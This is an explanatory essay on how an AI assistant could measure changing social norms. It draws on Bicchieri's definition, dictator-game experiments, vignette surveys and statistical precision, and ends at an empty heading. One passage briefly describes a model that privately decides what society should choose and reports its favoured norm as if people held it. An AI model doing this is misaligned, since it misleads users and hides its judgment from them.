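# How an AI system could measure social norms that change over time

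## Why an assistant has to estimate social norms

A social norm is an informal rule that people in a group prefer to follow as long as enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. Examples include tipping in restaurants and writing to a colleague whose parent has died. Nobody enacts these rules or keeps an official list of them, and they change, sometimes within a few years. AI assistants constantly encounter them when drafting letters, answering questions about manners and running errands. To respect a society's norms, an assistant therefore has to estimate what they currently are for a particular group and situation. The methods for doing this come from philosophy, economics and psychology.

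Suppose a user asks an assistant to help write a condolence letter to a colleague, and then asks whether the letter should mention the help. Twenty years ago the question would have made little sense, because the colleague could assume that the sender had written the letter or, at worst, copied parts of it from a book of model letters. Now that assistants are common, readers may see undisclosed help as a small deceit, or they may consider it no different from using a spelling checker and find a note about software tactless in a letter about a death. The right advice depends on what the people around the colleague expect this year, so the assistant can write a good letter and still give bad advice about disclosure.

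Smoking is an older example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) lists two behaviors that have become unacceptable, smoking in public without asking permission and using gender-laden language, which nobody worried about until fairly recently. Anyone who followed good advice from 1970 on either subject would embarrass themselves today.

### How a norm differs from a law, a moral rule, a convention and a habit

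The kind of rule determines what counts as evidence for it. Anyone can look up a law. A moral rule rests on argument and conscience, so counting the people who accept it does not settle whether it is right. The evidence for a social norm is what other people do and believe, so someone has to observe them or ask them.

To help tell these rules apart, we can ask what would happen to a person's reason for following one if everyone else in the group stopped following it and stopped caring whether anyone did.

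| Kind of rule | Example | If everyone else stopped, and stopped minding |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Brushing one's teeth in the morning | The person carries on, for the sake of their teeth |
| Moral rule | Not hurting someone for fun | The person still thinks it wrong |
| Law | Registering a death | The duty stands until a legislature or court removes it |
| Convention | Driving on the right | The driver moves to whichever side the others now use |
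| Social norm | Tipping in a restaurant | The diner has little reason left to tip |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts its tooth-brushing example with one about pay. People brush their teeth whatever they expect their neighbours to do, but nobody would ask for a salary in proportion to their education if they expected pay to depend on seniority.

Conventions are harder to separate from norms, since the driver and the diner are both guided by what others do. If everyone else kept to the rule but nobody would mind a breach, the driver would still stay on the right, because driving on the left among people who drive on the right is dangerous whatever anyone thinks of it. Many diners, however, would stop tipping. Social norms often cover things that people would rather not do, and people comply because they believe both that others comply and that others think they should. The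 philosopher Cristina Bicchieri made these beliefs a condition in her definition of a norm.

Behavior alone can mislead an observer about which norms a group holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a people of north-eastern Uganda. Turnbull reported that starving hunters went out alone to avoid sharing their prey, and went out of their way to avoid receiving gifts. These evasions make sense only if a rule about sharing was still in force, but an observer who counted acts of sharing would have recorded very few and might have concluded that the Ik had no such rule.

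Several kinds of rule can cover the same act. Many countries now ban smoking in restaurants by law, while only manners govern smoking at a friend's garden table. More than one kind of rule also applies to the condolence letter. If the colleague asks outright whether an AI helped and the sender lies, most people would judge the lie as a moral matter, however common such lies became. An assistant does not need a survey to advise against it. The survey would help the assistant advise on whether the sender should volunteer the information, because that depends on a social norm.

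### Naming the group, the situation and the date

The phrase "the norm on disclosing AI help" is incomplete, first because it doesn't specify a reference group, meaning the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to someone deciding whether to follow a norm. For the letter, these are probably the colleague, the colleague's family and others at the same workplace. The national population and the assistant's other users are poor substitutes. One person can also belong to many such groups and move between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people learn new norms fairly easily when they go from single to married or from student to faculty.

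The choice of group can reverse the answer. In a hypothetical country with equal numbers of older and younger adults, 60 per cent of all adults might think the sender should disclose, with 90 per cent of the older half agreeing but only 30 per cent of the younger half. An assistant that relied on the national figure would give bad advice to anyone writing to a young colleague. But the more narrowly a researcher defines the group, the fewer members there are to ask and the less certain the estimate becomes. Users also seldom say which group they have in mind, so the assistant has to guess or ask.

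Norms also depend on the situation. People who would want to know that software had drafted a condolence letter may not care whether it drafted a reply to a party invitation. A related example, in which only the audience changes, appears in the Model Spec, the public document in which the AI company OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. Cornelißen (2026) recounts it in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. A user once told the model that she was pregnant. The model may use that fact in a private reply to her but must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues.

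An estimate of a social norm can also go out of date, because norms can change quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports findings that new norms can form in a short time among complete strangers and that old patterns often end abruptly. These findings go against the theory, held by the sociologist Talcott Parsons in the 1950s, that people absorb a society's norms from infancy until conformity becomes part of their personality. According to the encyclopedia, this theory predicts that norms will change very slowly and only through intensive social interaction, in which case a ten-year-old estimate would usually be good enough. It is also hard to predict which norms will disappear. Wasteful or harmful norms can last, and Bicchieri gives the example of corruption, which persists even where it brings a society close to collapse.

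A usable statement of a norm is therefore long and rather clumsy. An example is "In December 2026, most staff at a certain kind of firm think that a person who used an AI assistant to write a condolence letter to a co-worker should say so." If any part of that statement changes, the estimate may no longer hold.

### Why a language model's picture of a society goes out of date

These assistants run on language models, which are programs that take in text and calculate what is likely to come next, one token at a time. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes a token as a small unit such as a word or a piece of a word. A developer trains the model on an enormous collection of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting program can continue any text. The developer then trains it further on text in the form of conversations, where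 it learns to produce the assistant's part.

Most of what a model can report about manners in a given society comes from its training data, which the developer has to stop collecting at some point in order to train the model. The date when collection ends is the training cutoff. Testing and release take further months, and people then use the model for months or years. If a model's data end in March 2026, its developer releases it in September, and an office uses it until September 2027, its information about the society will be at least eighteen months old by then. The model's parameters do not change when manners do, unless the developer trains it again.

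Some of what a model learns about social norms is much older than its training cutoff. Its training data includes decades of novels, advice columns and forum posts, with far more text about established customs than about one that is two years old. People also tend to write about a norm some time after they begin to follow it, and much of what they write is undated. A model with a recent cutoff can therefore still give an outdated answer, and researchers have examined the extent of this problem by comparing models' estimates with surveys.

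Many assistants can search the web, but searching helps less with norms than with published facts. A search for advice on using AI for condolence letters will turn up columnists and companies with something to sell, and neither group is a sample of the colleague's family and co-workers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec has mentioned social norms since its first version in May 2024, when OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed respect for them under the objective of reflecting well on the company. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, has a separate principle for social norms. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI gives the general reason for the revision, which is that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions do not address. According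 to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's definition of care, one of the five values, includes following the relevant social and professional norms.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), compares the new text with the previous one and gives more detail. OpenAI reasons that a model's work affects people other than the user, including those who appear in it and those who rely on it, so the bereaved colleague counts despite never having written to the assistant. Where several reasonable approaches fall within the norms, the model should briefly explain the important trade-offs if it has reason to think the user would want to compare them. This principle is a default. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, users and developers can change most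 of the rules, and OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection. A user who has decided against disclosure can presumably tell the model so.

The Model Spec also relies on social norms when it asks models to get explicit and specific permission before causing certain side effects. 日本時事新聞 reports that these include effects on other people that are worse than social convention accepts. This matters most for an assistant that acts without supervision. If it chases late replies on a user's behalf, for example, it has to estimate how many reminders people ordinarily put up with to know when it needs permission to send a stranger another one.

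It is much less clear how a model should make such an estimate. 日本時事新聞, Newsroom America and Constantin describe the duty to follow norms but no procedure for finding out what they are. OpenAI did add guidance on using context, such as past conversations and stored memories. Cornelißen reports that the model should weigh the usefulness of this material against the risk that it is outdated, is misread by the model or reaches the wrong audience. These concerns also apply to norm estimates, but a chat history is evidence about one user, who may be wrong about what everyone else expects.

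The examples in the Model Spec may not help much either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A norm that people still disagree about is a difficult case.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on the subject. The introduction explains that the company uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much of the training relies on human text. That is a reasonable account of how a model acquires any notion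 of tact. But, as already described, the text stops at the training cutoff and much of it is far older, so it is a weak source of information about current expectations. A model with good character can therefore still give offence, as a considerate person can after returning from ten years abroad.

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow these documents. Even a model that always did would need information about the society around it.

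### Respecting a norm without endorsing it

A person can respect a norm, by taking it into account when deciding what to do, without endorsing it as a good one. A guest who takes off their shoes at the door respects the household's rule but may still consider it fussy. Likewise, an assistant can tell a user what the readers of a letter will expect without implying that they are right to expect it.

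The distinction between estimating a norm and deciding how to act on it matters because many norms are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many are inefficient or widely unpopular, and that some discriminate against women and minorities. An estimate of a discriminatory norm can still be accurate, and people who want to end the norm need that estimate as much as anyone does. A survey can't determine what an assistant should do with the estimate, which depends on whom the norm harms and what the user is trying to achieve.

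Mixing up the report of a norm with advice about it can also spoil the estimate. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning in the new Model Spec against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". A model that reported the norm it favoured as though people already held it would come close to this, and the user would have no way to notice. It is safer to keep the report and the advice separate. If eight in ten of the colleague's co-workers would want to know about the AI, the assistant can give that figure to a user who finds the expectation silly, and then help write the letter without the disclosure.

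## What people do and what people think others expect

A figure such as "eight in ten co-workers want to know about the AI" could describe what the co-workers privately want or what they think their colleagues want, and either may differ from how they write their own letters. Bicchieri's definition of a social norm distinguishes all three.

### Bicchieri's definition, condition by condition

The definition of a social norm concerns a rule, a type of situation and a group. For example, the rule might be that anyone who drafts a condolence letter with an AI should say so, and the group might be the staff of one firm. In Bicchieri and Sontuoso's version, from *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (2020), people must first know the rule and recognise that it applies to the situation. A new employee who has never heard of disclosing AI help isn't following a norm about it, even if they happen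 to write all their letters by hand.

The definition then refers to two beliefs. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough others in the group follow the rule. A normative expectation is the belief that enough others think one ought to follow it. Sometimes people also expect punishment, which may be no more than gossip. The final condition is a conditional preference, meaning the person prefers to follow the rule if they hold both beliefs.

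The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people differ in how many others they need to see following a norm before they follow it themselves. One employee might disclose once half the office does, while another might wait for nine in ten. The encyclopedia adds that groups tolerate more deviance when a norm is new or seems unimportant.

Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist while nobody follows it. If every employee would disclose AI use if the others did, but each believes that the others don't, the norm exists even though no letter mentions AI. The Ik, the starving hunters who went out alone to avoid sharing, are a related case. Bicchieri writes in *The Grammar of Society* that they also repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and earn a favour in return.

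Bicchieri also gives the preference a mathematical form. In simplified notation, a person's utility is

U = m − k × L

where m is the person's own material payoff, L is the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes anyone else, and k is the person's sensitivity to the norm. Suppose someone has to divide $10 with a stranger, the norm is an equal split, and the only options are to keep $5 or $8. Keeping $5 gives a utility of 5. Keeping $8 costs the stranger $3 compared with the equal split, so it gives 8 − 3k. The person shares equally if k is greater than 1. In an extension that Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe, the second term disappears when the person doesn't expect the others to follow any rule. The same person, with the same k, then keeps $8.

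Bicchieri's definition doesn't require people to calculate. She calls it a rational reconstruction and accepts that people often follow norms automatically. Someone who always tells the truth may never have asked themselves whether they would continue if everyone else lied. If they would stop, their preference for honesty is already conditional.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood hold that a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members personally support it and a significant proportion know about that support. This definition differs from Bicchieri's when almost nobody privately supports a rule but almost everybody believes the others do. Such a rule can meet Bicchieri's conditions, but it can't meet those of Brennan and colleagues because too few members support it.

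### Descriptive and injunctive norms

Many psychologists use a different pair of terms, which Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced around 1990. A descriptive norm is what people in a group normally do, and an injunctive norm is what they consider appropriate. *Dictator Game Giving* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2014) describes a littering experiment that separated the two. Passers-by saw someone drop litter in a place that was already dirty, and they were less likely to drop their own if a cleaner had swept the existing litter into a pile. The amount of litter still showed that many people littered, but the pile reminded passers-by that somebody disapproved.

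Raihani and McAuliffe also describe a study in which 287 American households were told how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut back, while light users used more. Adding a smiling or sad face to the message removed that increase. Information about behaviour and information about approval therefore had separate effects.

Bicchieri argues in *Measuring Social Norms* that Cialdini's categories are too broad. Descriptive norms include both using umbrellas in the rain and driving on the right, though people would use umbrellas whatever their neighbours did. Injunctive norms include both good manners and the rule against harming innocent people. When an assistant learns that people have changed their behaviour, it should therefore change its advice only where people's choices depend on one another.

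### Four numbers and four diagnoses

A survey can measure four things about a practice: the share of people who do it, the share who privately disapprove of it, the average guess about how many do it, and the average guess about how many disapprove. The share who privately disapprove summarises people's personal normative beliefs, which are their views about what people ought to do, whatever others think. The average guesses summarise people's expectations, and researchers often reward accurate guesses. The figures below are invented and cover four workplaces, where the practice is sending a condolence letter without saying that an AI drafted it.

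| Workplace | Do it | Disapprove | Guess: do it | Guess: disapprove | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 85% | 10% | 80% | 15% | Habit |
| School | 10% | 85% | 50% | 40% | Shared moral view |
| Hospital | 10% | 75% | 15% | 80% | Norm in force |
| Law firm | 70% | 75% | 70% | 80% | Norm that people profess but break |

At the insurer, people send such letters to save effort, and hardly anyone minds or expects others to mind, so a user there has little reason to add a note about software. Staff at the school avoid the practice even though, on average, they believe that half their colleagues do it and that most don't disapprove. Conscience is a better explanation for this than their expectations of others. At the hospital, what staff do and think is consistent with what they guess their colleagues do and think, and a sender who doesn't mention the software takes a risk.

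The law firm is a difficult case because most staff break a rule that most of them support, and they know this about each other. Bicchieri describes a similar pattern in a culture where corruption is illegal and many people condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. An observer counting letters at the law firm would report no rule where a pollster asking for opinions would report a firm one.

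The law firm's 70 per cent would also be hard to obtain, since people don't like to admit such things. Bicchieri suggests having respondents secretly choose a number from one to six and then roll a die. If their number comes up, they say that they engage in the practice, whether or not they do. Otherwise they tell the truth. If p is the true share, the expected share of yes answers is 1/6 + (5/6)p, so 75 per cent of respondents saying yes implies that 70 per cent engage in the practice. The interviewer learns the figure for the group without knowing whether any individual who said yes was telling the truth. The same method works for private disapproval.

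The same average can come from very different guesses. The school's average of 50 per cent could mean that everyone guessed about half, or that half the staff guessed 5 per cent and the others 95. In the second case, many people would think the behaviour was very common among their colleagues, and their restraint would be the stronger evidence of a moral view. The guesses may also be badly wrong. If only 20 per cent of the hospital's staff disapproved while the average guess stayed at 80, this would be pluralistic ignorance, in which many people misjudge what most others think.

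Even accurate guesses don't establish that a social norm exists. The hospital's figures would look the same if its staff had a moral objection to undisclosed letters and simply knew that their colleagues shared it. Bicchieri makes the general point that consistent normative expectations suggest a norm but also fit a shared moral rule or a rule of prudence. To tell these apart, a researcher has to find out whether people would behave differently if their expectations changed.

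### Testing whether a preference is conditional

The simplest way is to ask people what they would do if most others behaved differently. Bicchieri warns that respondents, especially those with little education, can find such questions hard, and recommends a vignette, a short description of a situation and an action for them to judge. In one example, a Mr Afridi lives in a community where 90 per cent of people, including him, used to defecate in the open. Respondents are told that either 90 or 10 per cent do so now, and that either 90 or 10 per cent think it wrong, which gives four versions of the story. They then say how likely Mr Afridi is to continue.

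The same design would work for a nurse who has drafted a condolence letter with an AI. Suppose two hospitals both produce the figures in the table above, and researchers ask staff at each to predict whether the nurse will disclose the AI's help. The invented results below give the share who said yes.

| What the vignette states about colleagues | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 90% disclose, 90% think one should | 88% | 90% |
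| 90% disclose, 10% think one should | 86% | 55% |
| 10% disclose, 90% think one should | 85% | 35% |
| 10% disclose, 10% think one should | 84% | 10% |

At the first hospital, the answers barely change, as we would expect with a moral rule. At the second, the prediction falls by 55 points when fewer colleagues disclose, even if most still think one should, and by 35 points when fewer think one should disclose, even if most still do. Expectations about what colleagues do and about what they think one should do both matter there, as Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires. If only expectations about what colleagues do had mattered, the practice would look more like a fashion or a convention.

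The test takes longer to design and run than a direct question. It also measures what respondents believe would motivate a fictional nurse, and people can be wrong about motives, including their own. An experiment with real money avoids part of this problem because participants have to act.

### What happens when the two expectations conflict

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, ran such an experiment with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives money and decides how much to give another player, who has no say. The experimenters varied what dictators read before choosing. Some read that most participants in an earlier session had given generously, and others that most had been selfish. Other groups read what most earlier participants thought one ought to give, which was also either generous or selfish. The remaining groups received both kinds of information,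 which sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. According to Raihani and McAuliffe, a fair gift was at least 40 per cent of the money, a selfish one was 20 per cent or less, and dictators could not keep everything.

Bicchieri and Sontuoso report that both kinds of message changed what dictators expected and what they gave when the messages didn't conflict, but that only the information about behaviour had an effect when they did. Their explanation is that people who see others breaking a norm no longer feel bound by it.

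Raihani and McAuliffe describe the conflict result differently. They report that the share of dictators who split the money fairly did not differ between those who read that fairness was common but not expected and those who read that it was expected but not common. The stronger conclusion comes from an analysis of the dictators' own stated beliefs. *Do the Right Thing* reports in its abstract that, in cases of conflict, beliefs about what other dictators would choose significantly predicted a dictator's choice, while beliefs about what others thought right did not once the analysis controlled for beliefs about their choices.

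This is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups. A dictator who has decided to keep most of the money has a motive to believe that everyone else does the same, so the choice may have shaped the belief. *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games* also cites research in which people inferred whether others approve of a behaviour from how common it was. A message about what people do may therefore change normative expectations too.

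In 2014, Raihani and McAuliffe ran a dictator game online with 1,200 American dictators, who each had one dollar to divide. Some read that most players gave at least a set amount, either 20 or 50 cents, and others read that "it is suggested" that they give at least that much. Control groups read an irrelevant fact about the ages of people on the recruitment site. Bicchieri and Xiao's design had no equivalent control. In the 50-cent control group, 38 per cent gave half or more. The fitted model implies that this share was about 48 per cent among dictators who read what most players did and about 63 per cent among those who read the suggestion. Only the increase from the suggestion was clearly distinguishable from chance. At 20 cents, too, the suggestion increased giving, while the information about behaviour had no detectable effect.

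The experiments tested different things, even though their results look opposite. The suggestion seemed to come from the experimenter, whom participants may have regarded as an authority, and it didn't tell them what other players thought. Raihani and McAuliffe also never put the two messages in conflict. *Thinking of norms—or being told what they are*, a more recent paper on donations, still describes the findings from direct comparisons as conflicting. The evidence supports measuring both expectations, but it doesn't support the general rule, stated in Bicchieri's teaching slides, that expectations about behaviour matter more.

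### Which number should an assistant track?

One argument for tracking behaviour starts from Bicchieri's definition, under which people follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it. They form that expectation largely by watching what others do, so if most people visibly abandon a rule, it will soon stop binding anyone, whatever people say in surveys. An assistant that keeps recommending the rule gives outdated advice, and one that tracked behaviour would notice the change first.

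The inference from "most people do this" to "this is acceptable" is weak. At the law firm, a bereaved colleague may well be hurt by an undisclosed letter despite having sent a few themselves. Establishing that most people do something also requires behaviour that others can see, and an undisclosed letter looks like any other. Prohibitions are even harder to infer from behaviour, because an observer has nothing to record when people follow a rule such as Bicchieri's example of not staring at people one passes in the street. If nobody does something, there may be a rule against it or nobody may want to do it.

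Others might prefer private opinion, arguing that the point of respecting norms is to avoid hurting or wronging people. Whether the colleague feels hurt depends on what the colleague thinks, and other people may guess wrong about that, so an assistant should find out what members of the group think. The definition by Brennan and colleagues gives this view some support, because it includes personal attitudes in what a norm is. Data on private opinion are also easier to find, since large international surveys of values mostly ask for it.

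But private opinions can be a poor guide to how people treat one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur, who found that discriminatory behaviour depended more on what people believed society required of them than on what they personally thought right. A user who relied on private opinion could face criticism from colleagues who don't mind undisclosed letters themselves but believe everyone else does.

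This objection is also the main reason to track normative expectations. These expectations help distinguish a norm from a habit or a private conviction, and they affect what people are willing to say and do in front of others. The argument is that an assistant meant to respect norms should estimate the beliefs that keep them in place. Experimental evidence supports the premise that these beliefs matter. Bicchieri and Sontuoso report a study by Schram and Charness in which players in a dictator game changed their gifts after learning what a group of uninvolved people thought they should do.

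However, normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think is right, and people may hold them on little evidence and seldom check them. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* describes a dictator-game experiment in which dictators could look up either what others had done or what others thought right. Most looked when it was free, choosing the two about equally often, but more than 80 per cent would not pay even a very small fee. An assistant that repeated such beliefs without checking them against private opinion could help preserve a rule that hardly anyone wants. People also don't always do what they believe others think is right. In a bargaining experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, most participants believed that others considered either an equal split or a coin toss fair. When the other player could not tell whether a coin had decided the outcome,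 the most common choice was to take $8 of the $10 without flipping the coin.

The most useful number for the condolence letter is the private opinion of the people who will read it, followed by what they think others expect. Behaviour matters more if the user is worried about standing out. An assistant that stored only one of the four numbers could not tell the law firm from either the hospital or the insurer, depending on which number it kept. It is better to collect all four and report the one that answers the user's question.

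A more basic objection is that the norm may be unjust, and then it would be wrong to defer to any of these numbers. Bicchieri and Sontuoso cite Kenneth Arrow's 1972 models of job discrimination, in which employers could have profited by hiring from a racially disadvantaged group but did not because of discriminatory norms. Suppose such an employer asked an assistant how staff would react to hiring someone from that group. An accurate survey might show that few firms made such hires, that most people disapproved and that everyone knew it, but none of this would be a reason to discriminate.

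Separating the estimate from the advice, as described earlier, answers part of the objection, because the assistant can report the hostility and still argue for the hire. It also matters which figure the assistant reports. If 80 per cent of staff expect their colleagues to object but only 30 per cent object themselves, an employer who hears only the first figure may give up on a hire that most staff would accept. If most people really are prejudiced, the second figure won't support the hire either, and the case for it has to rest on law and moral argument.

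## Vignettes and rating surveys

An assistant needs estimates for many combinations of action, setting and relationship, and a separate poll on each would be slow and expensive. To cover many situations at once, researchers usually use vignettes. The story about Mr Afridi was a small example, with two features that each took two values. Larger surveys vary more features and ask each respondent to rate several versions.

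### Building the survey

The researcher first chooses features that might change people's judgment, called factors, and a few values for each, called levels. Each combination of levels, one per factor, is a vignette. *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research* (Steiner, Atzmüller and Su, 2016) describes a survey about fair pay in Austria that varied an imaginary employee's gender (two levels) and education, experience, industry and parental leave (three levels each), which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 vignettes. One describes Mr Lang, a 29-year-old architect with five years' experience and three months of parental leave. Respondents said what income would be fair for him.

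Few people would judge 162 vignettes carefully, so each respondent rated nine. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), an experiment on whether using AI at work makes people less willing to ask colleagues for help, has a similar design. It crosses four types of task with three other factors at two levels each, which gives 32 vignettes about AI use. Each participant read eight.

The simplest way to choose a subset is at random, but *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* warns that random subsets mix up the effects of different factors by chance. Suppose one respondent gets two condolence letters to close colleagues and two party replies to distant ones. If the respondent objects only to the letters, the reason could be the occasion or the closeness. These coincidences tend to even out over many respondents but may not in a small survey. Steiner and colleagues divided their vignettes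 into sets beforehand so that they could estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, but they could not fully separate the effects of some combinations of three or more factors from the effect of seeing a particular set.

### From raw averages to an interaction

Suppose a survey asks how appropriate it is to send a colleague a message that an AI drafted. The vignettes vary whether the sender mentions the AI, what the message is for, and how close the sender's relationship with the colleague is. Each of these three factors has two levels, which makes eight vignettes. The averages below are invented and use a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

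| Message | Recipient | Sender mentions the AI | Sender doesn't mention it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence letter | Close colleague | 6.2 | 2.4 | −3.8 |
| Condolence letter | Distant colleague | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.2 |
| Reply to a party invitation | Close colleague | 5.5 | 6.7 | +1.2 |
| Reply to a party invitation | Distant colleague | 5.7 | 6.5 | +0.8 |

The average rating is 5.8 for the four vignettes in which the sender mentions the AI and 4.8 for the four in which the sender stays silent about it. The difference of −1.0 is the main effect of silence, meaning its effect averaged over all the other circumstances.

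This figure doesn't describe either kind of message well. Silence lowers the average rating from 6.0 to 3.0 for condolence letters but raises it from 5.6 to 6.6 for party replies. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Here the interaction is the difference between the two effects, −3.0 − 1.0 = −4.0. The effect also depends on closeness: silence in a condolence letter lowers the rating by 3.8 points with a close colleague and 2.2 with a distant one. An assistant that stored only the main effect would give party guests the wrong advice and understate the risk to the mourner's colleague.

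Researchers usually get these figures from a regression, which fits an equation to all the individual ratings. If we ignore closeness, the equation here is

rating = 5.6 + 1.0 × S + 0.4 × C − 4.0 × S × C

where S is 1 if the sender is silent about the AI and C is 1 if the message is a condolence letter. Otherwise they are 0. A silent condolence letter therefore gets 5.6 + 1.0 + 0.4 − 4.0 = 3.0. It's easy to misread the +1.0 as the main effect of silence, but it applies only to party replies.

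### A survey of 555 everyday scenarios

Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, paired each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations to make 555 scenarios. The behaviours include drinking water, flirting and fighting, and the situations include a bus, a church, a job interview and one's own room. All the situations and 14 of the behaviours came from a 1974 study by Price and Bouffard, who had found their behaviours in students' diaries.

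The number of participants was also 555, by coincidence. The researchers recruited them in January 2023 through Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online studies. In the standard questionnaire, each person rated how appropriate ten randomly chosen behaviours would be in each of five randomly chosen situations (50 scenarios in all), using the same scale from 0 to 9.

If everyone had rated 50 scenarios, each scenario would have 50 ratings. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) reused the data to test language models and put the number at about 40. The shortfall probably arose mostly because the main survey left out "fight" by mistake, so the researchers ran an extra round in which 150 people rated only five behaviours each. If those people are among the 555, then 405 people gave 50 ratings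 each and 150 gave 25, which makes 24,000 ratings, or about 43 per scenario.

### How the number of ratings limits precision

The average of 40 people's ratings will differ somewhat from the average of the population they come from. The standard error measures how large this difference typically is:

standard error = s / √n

Here n is the number of ratings and s is their standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' ratings differ. Strimling and colleagues report a median standard error of 0.32. With 40 ratings, this implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, so a scenario with an average of 5.0 could plausibly have a true average from 4.4 to 5.6. Even with no other errors, about 28 of the 555 intervals will exclude the true average.

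The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so halving it takes four times as many, or 160 per scenario and nearly 90,000 in total. If a survey measures the same scenario in two years, with a standard error of 0.32 each time, the standard error of the change is √(0.32² + 0.32²), or about 0.45. A shift of less than 0.9 points could then easily be chance. In the example about AI-drafted messages, the same error in each of the eight averages would give a standard error of 0.23 for the main effect and 0.45 for the interaction, assuming that the averages are independent. The interactions that matter most for good advice therefore need more ratings than main effects do to reach the same precision.

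The standard errors in the American survey ranged from 0.04 to 0.53. Since the scenarios had similar numbers of ratings, most of this range must come from differences in how much the raters agreed. Nearly everyone gave the same answer where the standard error was 0.04, but a standard error of 0.53 means a standard deviation of more than 3 points, which suggests real disagreement.

The formula also assumes that the ratings are independent. This is reasonable for a single scenario, which each person rated once. But an average over several scenarios includes several ratings from each person, and these tend to be similar because some people are strict about everything. Teaching material from NCRM, Britain's National Centre for Research Methods, recommends statistical models that allow for this. If 50 people each give eight ratings, and any two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.3, the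 variance of the overall average is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times as large as the formula implies. The average of the 400 ratings is then about as precise as an average of 130 independent ones.

### What an appropriateness rating measures

Respondents to the American survey rated how appropriate a behaviour would be, with no instruction about whose standard to use. Someone who sees nothing wrong with cursing on a bus, but knows that other passengers would mind, could honestly answer 7 by their own standard or 2 by the other passengers'.

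Strimling and colleagues argue that the answer will be closer to 2. They think a rating reflects the respondent's perception of a shared standard more than personal preference. They cite earlier research in which people inferred others' attitudes when making social judgments. The word "appropriate" also suggests a public standard more than "good" or "acceptable to you" would. But the participants never said which standard they had in mind, so this is an interpretation.

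For most of the scenarios, it probably makes little difference whether respondents give their own view or what they think others expect. Almost everyone objects to fighting at a job interview, for example, and knows that others do too. It matters when the two differ. If half the respondents give their own view and average 7, while the other half report what they think others expect and average 3, the survey's result is 5, which describes neither people's own views nor the standard they perceive.

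A researcher can avoid this by asking two questions, one about the respondent's own opinion and one about what most people in a named group would say. Asking both takes longer, and respondents may still misreport their own opinions. They may also put little thought into guessing what others would say, which is one reason economists pay for accurate guesses.

An average rating, like the average guess in the earlier school example, does not show the response distribution, which is the share of respondents who chose each answer. A user about to send a letter would want to know whether everyone is lukewarm or some people are offended and the rest see no problem.

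### Who answers

Eriksson and colleagues aimed for a reasonable balance of men and women, older and younger people, liberals and conservatives, and people with and without college degrees. The groups' average ratings of the 37 behaviours had correlations between 0.97 and 0.99, so the groups agreed on which behaviours are more appropriate than others. However, the correlations would be just as high if one group rated everything two points lower. The ratings were also averaged over all 15 situations, so the groups could still disagree about particular ones, such as using a phone at a family dinner. The sample was also limited to people who had signed up to take online surveys.

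Surveying a convenient sample can give badly misleading results. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities voted by secret ballot on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, asked people to decide on invented applicants and compared their answers with the real votes. Voters had been about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than to reject similar Dutch applicants. A random sample of voters from the same municipalities reproduced this penalty. Students and staff at a Zurich university, who answered in the same format, showed no such penalty.

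The usual remedy is to draw a random sample from the right group and then weight the answers to match its known make-up. In the hypothetical country described earlier, 90 per cent of older adults and 30 per cent of younger ones favour disclosure. If 80 per cent of a sample is young, the survey will show 42 per cent support instead of 60. Weighting by age corrects the figure to 60, but only if the older people who answer surveys think like those who don't. Weighting a national sample won't show what people in one colleague's workplace expect unless the survey reached enough people in similar workplaces.

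### Wording and scales

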